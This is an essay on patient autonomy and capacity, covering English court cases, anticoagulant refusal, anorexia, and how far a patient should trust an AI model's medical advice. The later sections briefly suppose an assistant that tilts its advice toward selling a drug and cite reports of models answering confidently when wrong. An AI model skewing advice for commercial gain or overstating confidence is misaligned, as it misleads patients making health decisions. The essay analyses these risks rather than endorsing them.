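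A drawback of this answer is that an observer can often learn very little from a single choice. Deirdre, who will not give in to the clever teacher, looks much like Pat, the grandfather who will not change his mind about marriage, because both hold their positions against an argument they cannot answer. To tell them apart, we would have to know that Deirdre changes her mind when the facts about people's wellbeing change and that Pat doesn't. The chooser is not always better placed than an observer to judge. Emily, for example, thought she was just being weak.

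### The patient who says nothing about why

Three women might send an assistant the same one-sentence request for a schedule for stopping an anticoagulant, without saying why. The first has compared the risks using her cardiologist's figures and regards her reasons as private. The second has felt less and less like herself since she started the tablets, though she has never put this into words, and would feel better on a different medicine. The third dislikes the tablets because they look like the ones her husband took in the months before he died.

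The first two are responding to reasons, though only the first could say so. The third may not be, unless the distress itself is bad enough to count as a reason. Her silence is therefore not evidence that she lacks autonomy, or that she is responding to a reason she can't state. We could learn more from her history. If her reluctance began when the bruises began and eased when a doctor lowered the dose, it is probably a response to the treatment. Without such information, the assistant can rely only on the general presumption that an adult has enough of the ability to respond to reasons, which doesn't establish that she exercised it in this choice.

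Silent sensitivity could also achieve only so much in her case. Emily's unhappiness responded to things she met every day in the laboratory, and a skilled driver gets constant feedback from the road. But a raised risk of stroke can't be felt before the stroke happens. Someone who has never had a stroke can't have developed a habit or gut feeling that tracks the risk, so she can respond to that reason only by taking in what other people tell her. She needs to understand roughly what the cardiologist meant, though she doesn't have to explain her decision to anyone or be good at statistics.

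### Theorists who still require reflection

Some accounts of autonomy remain open to the objection because they require reflection. Gerald Dworkin defines autonomy as a capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and to accept them or try to change them, and Marilyn Friedman ties it to what a person cares about on reflection. The responsiveness-to-reasoning accounts that Buss and Westlund describe in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also require an ability to step back and reflect. Some rationalist accounts in medical ethics may be open to the objection too, depending on how much explicit evaluation they require. Westlund's own view, that an autonomous person must be prepared to answer for her commitments, is closer to requiring her to state a justification.

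Most of these theorists can reply that they require only a capacity, which Emily has whether or not she uses it. That reply is fair in her case but weak for the retired teacher, who has lost much of that capacity and still cares about kindness. These cases are less of a problem for endorsement theorists who base autonomy on caring, or on a person's most thoroughly integrated states of mind, as Arpaly and Schroeder do.

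Whittingham, in *Towards a Horizontal Theory of Autonomy*, raises a further objection to treating reflection as the final authority. Whenever a person examines one of her attitudes, she relies on other beliefs and values that she isn't examining. She can examine those later, but only by relying on others. So reflection never takes everything into account, and it cannot make a person's whole outlook her own.

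Whittingham nevertheless thinks reflection is useful, because it brings more considerations to bear on a choice. She discusses Gene Heyman's theory that addicts tend to compare the benefits of taking a drug with the benefits of abstaining *now*, when taking it always comes out better, and not over a month, when abstaining does. One of his examples is Patty, who used cocaine heavily for fifteen years and sold drugs to pay for it. After she was nearly arrested, she thought about her position as president of the parent-teacher association and about embarrassing her daughters. She stopped dealing, and then gave up cocaine because she could no longer afford both the drug and her family's food. Patty's case suggests that reflection can give people control they would otherwise lack, but it doesn't follow that they lack control whenever they haven't reflected.

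Requiring reflection or justification also tends to favour educated and fluent people. A lawyer who refuses treatment can list her reasons on request, while a farm worker with equally good reasons may shrug and say that he has had enough. If a doctor or an assistant treats the ability to state reasons as the mark of autonomy, the farm worker will face more interference just because he has had less schooling. This is worse because, as the confabulation experiments suggest, the lawyer's stated reasons may have had nothing to do with her decision. An assistant that knows its users only through what they type is especially likely to mistake fluency for autonomy.

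Arpaly also warns against calling people incompetent merely because their moral beliefs are false. Large parts of whole societies have sincerely held atrocious moral beliefs without all their members having developed a mental disorder. If false beliefs were enough to show incompetence, she argues, competent moral believers might turn out to be a minority. This counts against Wolf's suggestion that the slaveowners of the 1850s could not see what was wrong with slavery. It applies equally to a patient whose values seem foolish to her doctor. Her inability to argue for a conclusion he disagrees with is not enough to show that she cannot respond to reasons.

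## When a refusal ignores the evidence, is the error about facts or the dispute about values?

Some patients who refuse good treatment are ignoring the evidence. Others understand it but care more about something else, and their doctors may wrongly think they are ignoring it too. A woman who wants to stop her anticoagulant might have any of four reasons.

- She lacks information. Nobody has told her that an irregular heartbeat can cause a stroke, or nobody has told her in words she could follow.
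- She has a false belief that is open to correction. She thinks that only people with high blood pressure have strokes, and would drop the idea if her cardiologist explained.
- She has a false belief that no evidence moves. She is certain that she will never have a stroke, and no figure, scan or minor stroke makes any difference.
- She weighs the outcomes differently. She accepts the figures but thinks that bruises and daily tablets are too high a price.

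Doctors can supply missing information and correct an ordinary mistake. A woman who weighs the outcomes differently has made no factual mistake, but if Knutzen is right that ignorance of values matters as much as ignorance of facts, she could still be ignorant of something important. The immovable belief is the most puzzling case because it is about facts but is as hard to change by argument as any deep commitment.

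Missing information is sometimes the fault of the person judging the refusal. Solicitors Journal's *London Borough of Camden v BW* describes a 2026 case about a 27-year-old woman with autism, in which the court rejected an experienced psychiatrist's assessment although no other expert had contradicted him. He had not explored the loss of her placement with her, and an assessor can't tell how a person weighs a consequence without raising it with them.

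### Working out what a refusal depends on

Invented figures can help separate mistakes from preferences. Suppose the drug lowers the woman's risk of a stroke by 3 percentage points a year and raises her risk of a serious bleed by 1 point. She scores how bad each would be for her, giving a stroke 100 and a bleed 40. Each year the drug prevents 0.03 × 100 = 3 units of expected harm from strokes and adds 0.01 × 40 = 0.4 units from bleeds, so its net benefit is 2.6 units. If she scores the yearly burden of treatment at more than 2.6, her refusal is reasonable.

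A burden of 2.6 means she considers roughly 38 years of treatment as bad as one stroke. Many people would mind the tablets less, but someone who minded them more would not be wrong about any medical fact.

The woman who denies the risk believes she was never going to have a stroke, so she thinks the drug cannot prevent one. In her view, it only adds a risk of bleeding, and its net benefit is −0.4. If she accepted the figures, her decision would depend on how much she minds the treatment.

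| The patient | Net benefit as she sees it | Yearly burden | Her choice now | Her choice if she accepted the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the risk and minds treatment a little | 2.6 | 1 | Continue | Continue |
| Accepts the risk and minds treatment a lot | 2.6 | 4 | Stop | Stop |
| Denies the risk and minds treatment a little | −0.4 | 1 | Stop | Continue |
| Denies the risk and minds treatment a lot | −0.4 | 4 | Stop | Stop |

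Both women who deny the risk are mistaken, but only one refuses because of her mistake, and the other would refuse anyway. A doctor or an assistant could try to tell them apart by asking, "Suppose your cardiologist were right about your risk. Would you still want to stop?" Either woman can answer this without giving up her belief. It also helps to ask whether she would keep taking a drug that caused no bruises and needed only one dose a year.

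The evidence can matter even if she doesn't believe everything her cardiologist tells her. If her burden is 1, the drug is worth taking once she thinks it lowers her risk of stroke by more than 1.4 points. So she has reason to continue even if she thinks the cardiologist's figure is twice the true one.

The calculation assumes she is content to go by averages, but a reasonable person might care especially about avoiding the worst outcome. She might also think a bleed caused by her own tablet is much worse than a stroke that simply happens to her. If she scored a bleed at 300, the drug would have no net benefit. Asking about the cardiologist also can't separate a belief that is open to correction from one that is not, because both women might answer, "Yes, if he were right I'd carry on."

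The method fails more seriously when a person's values shape what she believes. The woman may find the risk so hard to believe in because she hates the tablets. If she then supposes that the risk is real, she might decide that the bruises are unbearable after all, because her wish to stop is producing both the belief and the scores. The question works only if her values stay the same when we imagine her beliefs changing, and sometimes they don't.

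### The case of Sudiksha Thirumalesh

Sudiksha Thirumalesh was born with a rare, incurable mitochondrial disease. In August 2022, while she was studying for her A levels, pneumonia and Covid put her in intensive care in Birmingham. According to the Court of Appeal's *Thirumalesh Chellamal Hemachandran v Sudiksha Thirumalesh (Deceased)* (2024), she depended on a ventilator, a feeding tube and regular dialysis for the rest of her life. By March 2023 her doctors were recommending palliative care.

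She disagreed with her doctors about why she was ill and how long she had to live. They told her she might have only days or weeks. She thought long Covid was damaging her breathing, and she wanted to live long enough to try an experimental nucleoside treatment in North America. Wheeler (2024) explains in *Testing mental capacity* that patients with a similar condition appeared to benefit from nucleosides if they started early, but researchers were still some way from being able to treat hers. She said she wanted to "die trying to live", and put her chance of some recovery at no more than 50 per cent.

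One psychiatrist, Dr Bagchi, reported in April 2023 that the patient had full capacity. The patient refused to speak to another, Dr Mynors-Wallis, who concluded without meeting her that she lacked capacity, relying on her age and on research into the effects of long stays in intensive care. He met her in the summer and changed his mind. At the hearing in August, both psychiatrists and the Official Solicitor, who was representing her, thought that she had capacity, and only the hospital trust disagreed.

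Wellesley, Wilkinson and Moore (2025) report in *Wish to die trying to live* that the two psychiatrists reached the same conclusion for different reasons. One thought that she simply had a different opinion about how soon she would die. The other called her belief "fixed and false", but attributed it to the views she shared with her family rather than to any impairment of her mind. So they did not agree about whether she had failed to take in the evidence.

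Mrs Justice Roberts nevertheless found that Sudiksha lacked capacity. *When does disbelieving your doctor shade into incapacity?*, a commentary on the website Mental Capacity Law and Policy, sets out her reasoning. She held that a person must believe information is reliable and true in order to use or weigh it, and that Sudiksha did not believe what her doctors told her. Roberts also had to find an impairment of, or disturbance in, the functioning of Sudiksha's mind or brain. No doctor had diagnosed one, but Roberts thought a year of painful treatment, with patients dying nearby, had probably produced one. The Official Solicitor objected that the trust was using the same disbelief to show both the impairment and the inability to use or weigh information. Roberts replied that she was relying on all the evidence of trauma, including Sudiksha's episodes of acute distress.

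Sudiksha died on 12 September 2023, before any court had decided what treatment would be best for her. Her parents appealed, and in July 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled that the judge had made an error of law.

Three sections of the Mental Capacity Act 2005 are relevant, and none mentions belief. Under section 3(1), a person is unable to make a decision if she cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate her decision. Section 2(1) adds that the inability must be due to an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. Under section 1(4), no one may treat a person as unable to decide merely because her decision is unwise.

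Judges had themselves added belief to the test for capacity. Lady Justice King, whose judgment Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Belief and mental capacity* quotes at length, traced the mistake to a 2007 case in which Mr Justice Munby treated belief as part of understanding. He relied on *Re MB*, a 1997 Court of Appeal decision, but the judges in that case had said only that disbelief *may* show incapacity. King returned to that weaker position. She treated the absence of belief as relevant evidence that will, in some cases, lead a court to find that a person cannot use or weigh the information, but that does not prove incapacity by itself. The trust's own barrister retreated to this position during the hearing.

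King also held that Roberts had not given sufficient reasons for rejecting the experts' unanimous conclusion. She did not decide whether Sudiksha would have passed the test if Roberts had applied it correctly. Once the finding of incapacity was gone, the presumption of capacity applied again. The ruling therefore protects people like Sudiksha without establishing that they respond to reasons.

### Was she mistaken, or did she want something different?

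If someone had asked Sudiksha to suppose that she had only weeks to live wherever she went, she might still have refused palliative care, as her words "die trying to live" suggest. If so, her false belief made little difference to her refusal. But she planned to survive until she could travel for treatment, which made sense only if the treatment was a real possibility. It is hard to know whether she would still have refused, because one psychiatrist did not discuss palliative care with her and she was unwilling to discuss it with her lead doctor.

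Wellesley and colleagues give three reasons against treating disbelief as incapacity. The first is that values affect what people believe, and doctors should not overrule a patient because of her values. Their main example is hope, since someone who badly wants to live may find a grim prognosis hard to accept. Hope makes the patient's disbelief understandable, but it doesn't show that her disbelief responds to reasons. Wanting to live is a reason to look for treatments, not evidence that any of them works. A better defence seems to be that she had some evidence as well as hope, since she had survived two respiratory arrests that July and had proved her doctors wrong before.

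They also distinguish people who choose not to believe something from people who cannot believe it. A vaccine sceptic who rejects what every health professional tells him can still decide whether to have a vaccine, whereas someone whose delusions prevent him from believing any doctor arguably cannot. This distinction resembles the one between Randy, who could get off the couch, and Fred, who could not leave his house, but it is hard to apply to beliefs. Wellesley and colleagues note that Roberts wrote of Sudiksha "refusing" to accept her prognosis, and infer that she was acting voluntarily. Yet people also say that a man "refuses to believe" his wife is dead when he may be unable to believe it.

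Their last reason is that Sudiksha's family shared her beliefs. If those beliefs made her incapable of deciding, they should make her parents and brother incapable too, but nobody thought they were. The family's agreement is good evidence that she had no disorder, but weaker evidence that she could respond to reasons, since a whole family may be unable to face the same fact.

English law avoids this problem by requiring an impairment. Pat, the grandfather whom no evidence will persuade about marriage, is unresponsive in the way that interests Weimer, but no court would take his decisions away from him. Wilkinson, Moore and Wellesley (2024), in *Court rules that patients have a right to disbelieve doctors*, compare a doctor to a guide who gives directions and corrects misunderstandings, but ultimately lets the traveller walk the wrong way. This is a sensible rule about who should decide, but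 it is not a theory of what it is to decide well, or even to govern oneself.

### Insight and panic

Doctors often say that a patient "lacks insight" when she doesn't accept that she is ill. In the Court of Protection's *CT (Capacity), Re* (2025), Mrs Justice Theis considered whether capacity requires insight. CT was a man in his fifties who had suffered a head injury at the age of 12 and had lived on the streets for long periods. Most of the clinicians found that he could not decide about his care and where to live, but the social workers found that he could. The judge who first heard the case decided that CT had to be able to weigh the fact that he had mental impairments and that they affected his decisions, and concluded that he lacked capacity because he could not do this.

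Theis allowed the appeal because this reasoning was circular. If a man must be able to weigh his own impairment, and the impairment prevents him from doing so, then having it almost guarantees that he fails. She held that insight is not part of the statutory test, although a lack of it may be relevant, and she warned assessors against "pathologising disagreements". She sent the case back to the first judge without deciding whether CT had capacity.

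CT had told a social worker that he was no longer physically able to get around and look after himself on the streets. He could recognise this as a good reason not to go back, whatever he thought of his diagnosis. Still, facts about one's own mind can be ordinary reasons too. Someone who knows she forgets things has a reason to put her tablets in a labelled box. So insight sometimes bears on a decision, but an assessor has to show how. Under Theis's ruling, the assessor must also record what "lack of insight" means in the particular case.

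The Court of Appeal's *Re MB* (1997) concerns a refusal that fits none of the four explanations. Miss MB was 40 weeks pregnant, and her baby was lying feet first. Her obstetrician put the risk to its life or health at 50 per cent. She understood this and wanted a caesarean section. She signed consent forms more than once, but she was terrified of needles and kept withdrawing her consent when the anaesthetist approached. On the last occasion she got on to the operating table, then pushed the mask away. The judges upheld a declaration that doctors could lawfully operate. The next morning she signed another form, cooperated, and had a healthy boy.

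She had no false belief about the operation, and she said the baby's safety was worth more than avoiding a needle. But she lacked reactivity because, in the psychiatrist's view, she could consider nothing but the needle or mask in her panic.

The judges also restated Lord Donaldson's rule that a competent patient's reasons for refusing may be irrational. The Independent's *Law Report* quotes them as using "irrational" for a decision "so outrageous in its defiance of logic" that no sensible person could have reached it. Such a decision may be evidence of incapacity but is not incapacity itself. King later treated disbelief the same way.

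### Criteria in the clinic

Most clinicians in the United States judge capacity by four abilities, which Harcarik, Kim and Millum list in *The ability to value* as understanding, appreciation, reasoning and communicating a choice. Understanding means grasping what the doctor has said, and appreciation means accepting that it applies to oneself. The woman who can repeat her cardiologist's figures but thinks they concern other people understands the risk without appreciating it.

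Thomas Grisso and Paul Appelbaum turned these criteria into a structured interview, the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment (MacCAT-T). The interviewer describes the disorder and the treatment, asks the patient to explain them in her own words, and asks whether she has any reason to doubt that the description fits her. He also asks how she reached her choice and how it might affect her daily life. Each ability gets its own score, but there is no overall pass mark, so the clinician must decide whether the scores are good enough for the decision at hand.

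Grisso and Appelbaum count a patient's disbelief as a failure of appreciation only if it is seriously irrational or unrealistic, results from impaired thinking or feeling, and is relevant to the treatment decision. A healthy woman who stubbornly denies her risk would therefore pass, for much the same reason she would pass in an English court. The MacCAT-T helps assessors ask their questions in a more orderly way, but they must still judge for themselves which beliefs are seriously irrational.

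### Rational beliefs and refusals of blood

Julian Savulescu and Richard Momeyer argue in *Should informed consent be based on rational beliefs?* (1997) for a more demanding ideal, in which giving patients information is not enough.

1. Holding true beliefs about one's options promotes autonomy, because people choose in order to bring about one outcome and not another.
2. Doctors should inform patients because information helps them to form true beliefs.
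3. Information does this only if the patient thinks about it rationally.
4. So doctors who care about autonomy should also care about how well their patients reason.

Savulescu and Momeyer distinguish rational belief from rational choice. An autonomous patient may do something foolish in light of what she believes, but her beliefs should be rational. Their main example is the Jehovah's Witness who refuses a life-saving blood transfusion because she thinks God forbids it. Witnesses base this belief on biblical passages about eating blood, and Savulescu and Momeyer argue that this interpretation doesn't hold up under careful thought. They want doctors to discuss such beliefs with patients, though many would politely avoid the subject, but they do not conclude that doctors may transfuse Witnesses by force.

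Jonathan Pugh's rationalist account follows Derek Parfit in holding that a desire is rational if it depends on beliefs that would, if they were true, give the person a reason to have it. Pugh can therefore respect unusual values without approving of them. But the woman who denies her risk of a stroke meets this condition, since anyone who ran no risk would have good reason to stop. So Pugh also needs a standard for beliefs, and he holds that false beliefs undermine autonomy when they concern something the person must understand to make the decision at all.

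A Witness who thinks that she would lose eternal life by accepting blood also passes the test for desires, because if she were right, no benefit of a transfusion could outweigh the loss. How we judge her refusal then depends on how we judge her belief. If we suppose the facts otherwise, so that God does not forbid transfusions, she would accept one like anybody else. Her refusal therefore depends on a factual belief, and no medical evidence will change it. On this description, she is just like the woman who is certain that she will never have a stroke, which is an awkward result for the method of supposing the facts otherwise.

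Few people think that doctors should regard the two women in the same way. The relevant difference seems to be that the Jehovah's Witness accepts the medical evidence, while the other woman disputes the evidence about the risk she is deciding whether to run. The Witness agrees that she will probably die without blood, and she may have decided years earlier what she would want in such an emergency. This seems a better explanation than treating religion as a special case, which would be hard to justify to an atheist with equally firm convictions.

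Savulescu and Momeyer could reply that this shows only that the Witness responds to evidence *within* her religion. She might rethink her view if her church changed its teaching, but nothing would make her question the church. That reply is fair, but many people hold some political or moral convictions in the same way, and few of them would be left alone if that required rational belief. Rational belief works much better as something for doctors to aim for when they talk to patients.

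A refusal on religious grounds can also fail to be the patient's own. LCCSA's *Re T (Adult Medical Treatment Without Consent)* (1992) summarises a case in which a woman refused blood under the influence of her mother, a Jehovah's Witness, and the Court of Appeal upheld the doctors' right to treat her. The wording of such a refusal may be the same as a lifelong believer's.

### Illnesses that change what people care about

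Some psychiatric disorders affect what a person values without affecting her grasp of the facts. These disorders make it difficult to correct people's factual mistakes while leaving their values alone, which has seemed possible so far.

Jacinta Tan and colleagues studied this in *Competence to make treatment decisions in anorexia nervosa* (2006). They interviewed ten female patients aged 13 to 21 and eight sets of parents, and tested the patients with the MacCAT-T. The patients generally did well on the test. They knew they were ill and could explain what might happen if they didn't eat. But in the interviews, some described being thin as more important than anything else, including staying alive. A study of ten patients can't show how common this is, but a few clear cases are enough to raise the problem. If a patient scores weight gain as worse than death, the calculation used for the anticoagulant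 will favor refusing food.

Depression can have a similar effect. Suppose the woman taking the anticoagulant becomes severely depressed and stops caring what happens to her. She now scores a stroke at 5, a bleed at 2 and the effort of taking a daily tablet at 1. The drug's net benefit is only 0.13, far less than the effort, so she stops taking it. She accepts every figure, and her arithmetic is correct. Six months later she has recovered, scores a stroke at 100 again, and is appalled that anyone let her stop.

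Depression can also distort beliefs. Gareth Owen and colleagues argued in 2015 that some severely depressed people cannot imagine a future that differs from the present. A patient who says treatment is pointless may be making a false prediction, expressing indifference, or both, and she may be unable to say which.

A value-neutral standard of capacity would assess how a person reaches her decision without assessing what she cares about. Its defenders can deal with these cases in several ways, such as disregarding values that a disorder has produced, which Tan and colleagues call pathological values. But bereavement, parenthood and religious conversion also change people's values, and we don't disregard the results. Defenders have to explain why illness is different without saying that the values it produces are bad, because the standard would then no longer be neutral.

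Another option is to appeal to what the person valued before she fell ill. This works well for the depressed woman, whose indifference is recent and will probably pass. It helps little with a woman of 25 who has had anorexia since she was 12, because she has no earlier adult values to appeal to. Asking whether she endorses her values does not help either, since some patients with anorexia regard the illness as part of who they are.

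Fabian Freyenhagen and Tom O'Shea conclude in *Hidden substance* (2013) that neutral accounts count some people as autonomous even though their disorders have undermined their autonomy. Jules Holroyd's *Clarifying capacity* (2012) also examines the role of values and reasons in the Mental Capacity Act's test. Natalie Banner argues in *Unreasonable reasons* (2012) that assessors cannot avoid normative judgements when they ask whether someone is using or weighing information. They have to judge whether she is handling the evidence, her values and her emotions as a person ought to. Banner wants assessors to recognise that they are making these judgements, since a checklist can't replace them.

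Others have tried to find a standard that takes account of values without imposing the assessor's own. Harcarik and colleagues propose adding an ability to value to the usual four criteria, while still protecting patients whose values are unusual or unpopular. *Affect, Values and Problems Assessing Decision-Making Capacity* (Hawkins, 2023) defines capacity as the ability to track one's own interests at least as well as most people can. Both proposals fit the case of the severely depressed woman, who can hardly care about anything. They also assume that some things are worth caring about or are in a person's interests, but Knutzen's account of autonomy assumes at least as much.

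Anorexia is harder, because a patient may care about her family, her friends and her exams and still value thinness above them all. One possible test is to vary what is at stake. The woman who hates her anticoagulant would take it if it lowered her risk of a stroke by 20 points a year instead of 3, because the net benefit of 19.6 would then outweigh her burden of 4. If nothing could make a patient with anorexia accept gaining a little weight, the priority she gives thinness seems analogous to a belief that no evidence could change.

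But the Jehovah's Witness will not give way either, however much the doctors offer her, and most parents would also refuse to betray a child. An assessor who respects these refusals but overrides the patient with anorexia cannot justify the difference only by how firmly the patient holds her values, and must be willing to say that being thin is not worth dying for.

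## Is rejecting an expert AI's advice a failure to respond to reasons?

The woman who wants to stop her anticoagulant can't feel her risk of a stroke, so suppose she asks the assistant whether she needs the drug. It says she does, and she doesn't believe it. Whether she is ignoring a reason depends on what kind of reason its advice gives her.

The risk of a stroke makes the drug worth taking, and the advice is only evidence about that risk. Someone can have good evidence without understanding its basis. A sailor who knows no meteorology has a reason to stay in harbour when a reliable forecaster predicts a gale. Likewise, if the assistant is reliable about anticoagulants, its verdict gives the woman a reason to think she ought to take one. That reason is evidence-relative, so she has it even if the verdict is wrong.

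A woman who takes the tablets only because a reliable adviser recommends them recognises that there is a good reason to take them, but she may not know what it is. Her position is the opposite of Huckleberry Finn's, since he responds to a good reason without recognising it as one.

Freiman (2023) argues that beliefs people take from a conversational AI fit neither of the usual categories, testimony and instrument readings. Unlike a thermometer, an assistant answers in sentences, but it may not intend to tell people something the way a witness does. It can still give the woman a reason. Thermometers and witnesses are both evidence because each is more likely to indicate that something is so if it is so, and an assistant can meet that condition too.

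According to *Theoretical Anarchism* (2014), most epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge and belief) seem tacitly to deny that anyone has authority over belief in the way that a government might have authority over action. On their view, a patient who disbelieves her doctor is not like a soldier who disobeys an order. The article argues that either both kinds of authority exist or neither does, unless there is a relevant difference between them. One difference seems to be that an order can create a reason, while advice only supplies evidence. A soldier may have had no reason to march north until the order came, but the drug was either worth taking or not before anyone gave advice about it. So the woman hasn't disobeyed anybody, and if she has made a mistake, it is in how she judged the evidence.

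### Replacing one's own judgement or adding to it

Some philosophers think an expert's judgement should replace one's own. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) attributes the classic version of this view, pre-emption, to Linda Zagzebski, who drew on Joseph Raz's work on authority. Pre-emption implies that once the woman recognises the assistant as an authority on anticoagulants, she should stop weighing her own reasons and believe what it tells her. Jennifer Lackey defends the rival "total evidence" view, on which the woman should give the expert's judgement a lot of weight but keep weighing her own reasons.

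*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) explains the main argument for pre-emption, which is that if an authority has a reliably better track record than you, any compromise between its judgement and yours risks making you less accurate. Suppose the woman and the assistant each answer a hundred yes-or-no questions about medicines. She gets 60 right and it gets 90 right, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on about 42 questions, and the assistant will be right about 36 of those. If she always adopts its answer, she gets 90 right. If she keeps her own answer in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, she gets only 75.

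However, she would get 96 right if she could pick out the six questions on which she is right and the assistant is wrong. So the case for weighing depends on whether she can tell when the assistant has made a mistake. She often can't, but sometimes she has information the assistant lacks, and pre-emption would require her to ignore it.

Pre-emption also guards against counting the same evidence twice. If being fairly young makes the woman doubt that she needs the drug, and the assistant has already taken her age into account, she shouldn't discount its verdict because of her age. A total evidence theorist can accept this, since weighing evidence properly includes noticing when two pieces overlap.

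Lackey objects that pre-emption can trap people in irrational communities. A young man who has grown up trusting the leader of a sect would have to set aside the doubts that might free him. Zagzebski's defenders could reply that the leader isn't really an authority. That may be true, but the young man can't find out without using the reasons he is supposed to have set aside.

Lange thinks AI makes such problems worse. Because a system is so often right, its users may assume it has already considered everything they know. Its answers may also lack the hesitation and self-doubt that would make us question a human expert. And a doctor who adopts a diagnosis from a system that gives no reasons has abandoned her own grounds without gaining new ones. These points apply better to a program that labels scans than to a conversational assistant, which will usually give reasons when asked. But those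 reasons may not be what produced the verdict, so asking for them is less of a safeguard than it seems.

Lange therefore proposes a total evidence view for AI, under which a user should defer to a system she recognises as an authority unless one of four things is true.

- The question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved itself.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
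- A comparably reliable authority, human or artificial, disagrees with it.
- She has reasons of her own that it plausibly has not considered.

This is closer to pre-emption than Lange suggests, because a user with none of these grounds just defers, and defenders of pre-emption can allow for exceptions too. The exceptions still matter, since the user has to keep using her own judgement to notice when one applies. If the woman's cardiologist agrees with the assistant, she can't appeal to a disagreement between authorities. But if she once had a bleeding ulcer and never mentioned it, she has a good reason to hold back from following the advice.

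### Whether an assistant can be an authority

On the standard view, an authority knows or understands much more about a subject than novices do. Large language models may have no beliefs, in which case they know nothing and cannot be authorities on this view. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, reports that Rico Hauswald responds by revising the standard view. For Hauswald, deferring to a language model means treating its outputs as indicators of the truth that are strong enough to justify believing what they suggest. Outputs can be such indicators if they are reliably related to the truth, whether or not the model believes anything.

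Mizrahi disagrees, arguing that language models may be "bullshit machines" and that they cannot take responsibility for their outputs. Philosophers usually follow Harry Frankfurt in using "bullshit" to mean talk produced without regard for whether it is true. Neither point shows that the woman has no reason to believe the assistant. A process that has no regard for truth can still be right most of the time if its makers selected it for giving correct answers, and people rely on thermometers without holding them responsible for their readings. Accountability matters indirectly. Cardiologists know that the woman can report a careless one to a regulator, which is some evidence that they take care. With an assistant, she has to ask whether the company that runs it faces similar pressure.

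IBME's *New Publication*, a notice from a biomedical ethics institute in Zurich, summarises a more moderate position. Andrea Ferrario, Alberto Termine and Alessandro Facchini argue that AI systems cannot be experts but can have a weak kind of authority in certain contexts. Lange also doubts that many current systems easily qualify as authorities. He thinks some programs for reading medical images come close, because they do one narrow job, have gone through rigorous clinical testing and let doctors question odd results. A general-purpose assistant is much less obviously an authority, but its advice could still be worth listening to, because advice doesn't have to come from an authority to count as evidence.

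### How far the advice should move her

Suppose that, before asking the assistant, the woman thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that she needs the drug, meaning that her risk of stroke would be high without it and much lower with it. She also believes that the assistant is right 90 per cent of the time, both about people who need the drug and about people who don't.

On her figures, 300 of every 1,000 women in her position need the drug, and the assistant correctly tells 270 of them that they do. It also wrongly tells 70 of the other 700 that they need it. So it tells 340 women that they need the drug, and 270 of them, or about 79 per cent, do. Since it has told her the same thing, she should now be about 79 per cent confident that she needs it.

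If she thinks the assistant is right only 55 per cent of the time, its advice should hardly affect her confidence. It would tell 165 of the 300 women who need the drug that they need it, but it would also say this to 315 of the 700 who don't. Only 165 of those 480 women would need the drug, so her confidence should rise to about 34 per cent. She would be right to remain doubtful, though an observer who saw only her doubt might think she was ignoring the evidence.

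In general, if *p* is her confidence beforehand and *r* is how often she thinks the assistant is right, her new confidence should be *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)). If the assistant is right 90 per cent of the time overall, she should be less than 90 per cent confident after it recommends the drug. Most women in her position don't need the drug, so false alarms make up more than 10 per cent of its recommendations to take it.

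The assistant's answer is also evidence of how reliable the assistant is. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the assistant is right 90 per cent of the time and that it is right 55 per cent of the time. After hearing its answer, she should be about 53 per cent confident that she needs the drug. But she should also lower her confidence that the assistant is right 90 per cent of the time, from 50 to about 41 per cent, because a more accurate assistant would have been less likely to give an answer that she had reason to think false.

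So it can be rational to lose some trust in an adviser who says something surprising. But anyone can protect a belief this way, by deciding that whoever disagrees with it must be unreliable, and the formula can't prevent this. If the woman starts out 1 per cent confident that she needs the drug, a 90 per cent reliable assistant should raise her confidence only to about 8 per cent. If she is completely certain that she doesn't need it, no adviser can change her mind. She could apply the formula correctly in both cases, so whether she is responding to reasons depends on whether her initial confidence and her trust in the assistant are themselves responsive to evidence.

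### What her trust should depend on

Magnus's *On trusting chatbots* surveys the ways we decide whether to believe familiar sources, such as newspapers, websites and strangers, and argues that chatbots present a new challenge. A stranger who knows nothing about medicine will often show it in how he talks, but a chatbot may write just as fluently when it is wrong as when it is right.

The best evidence about an assistant is its track record on questions like hers. A good record on exam questions is weaker evidence, because those questions contain all the facts a candidate needs, whereas a worried patient has to decide what to mention. Her own experience may not help much. Even if the assistant's recipes have always worked, that is little evidence about its advice on strokes. And if she follows that advice and stays well, she will never know whether she would have had a stroke without the drug.

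She also shouldn't put much weight on how confident the assistant sounds. Landes (2025), in *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, reports research finding that AI models had become more likely to answer questions they get wrong. Models have changed a lot since then, so she would need newer evidence about the one she uses. To illustrate the problem, suppose one assistant answers 80 of 100 questions, gets 72 right and says it can't answer the other 20. Another answers all 100 and gets 78 right. The second gives more correct answers, but each of its answers deserves less trust, because only 78 per cent are correct, compared with 90 per cent for the first.

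Opacity is a weaker reason for distrust than many people assume. Companies keep many details of their models' training secret, and even someone who knew them all couldn't work out how likely a particular answer was to be true. But doctors have prescribed useful medicines without knowing how they worked. Lange thinks opaque training data can justify withholding trust, but he also endorses the view that trust depends on reliable outputs and doesn't necessarily require transparency. Opacity is harmful because it makes it hard to tell which answers are wrong, and only someone who can tell does better by weighing the AI's advice than by deferring to it.

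Commercial interest matters because it can make one kind of error more common than the other. Suppose the company behind the assistant earns money when people fill prescriptions. The assistant still tells 90 per cent of the women who need the drug that they do, but it says the same to 60 per cent of those who don't. When the woman hears that she needs the drug, her confidence should rise only from 30 to about 39 per cent. If the same assistant told her that she *didn't* need it, she should take this very seriously, because that advice would go against the company's interest.

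The assistant may also lack important facts about her life. Suppose it is right 90 per cent of the time about people who tell it everything relevant, and 55 per cent of the time about people who leave something out. If half of its users leave something out, a published accuracy of 72.5 per cent would be correct overall but wouldn't apply to either group. But the woman often knows which group she is in. If she kept quiet about her ulcer, she shouldn't give the advice much weight. She could also mention the ulcer and ask again, as Lange recommends, which is usually better than guessing what difference it would have made.

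| What she believes about the assistant | How often it says "you need it" to women who do | How often it says so to women who don't | Her confidence after hearing "you need it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is right 90% of the time | 90% | 10% | 79% |
| It is right 55% of the time | 55% | 45% | 34% |
| It might be either, with equal chances | 72.5% | 27.5% | 53% |
| It leans towards selling the drug | 90% | 60% | 39% |

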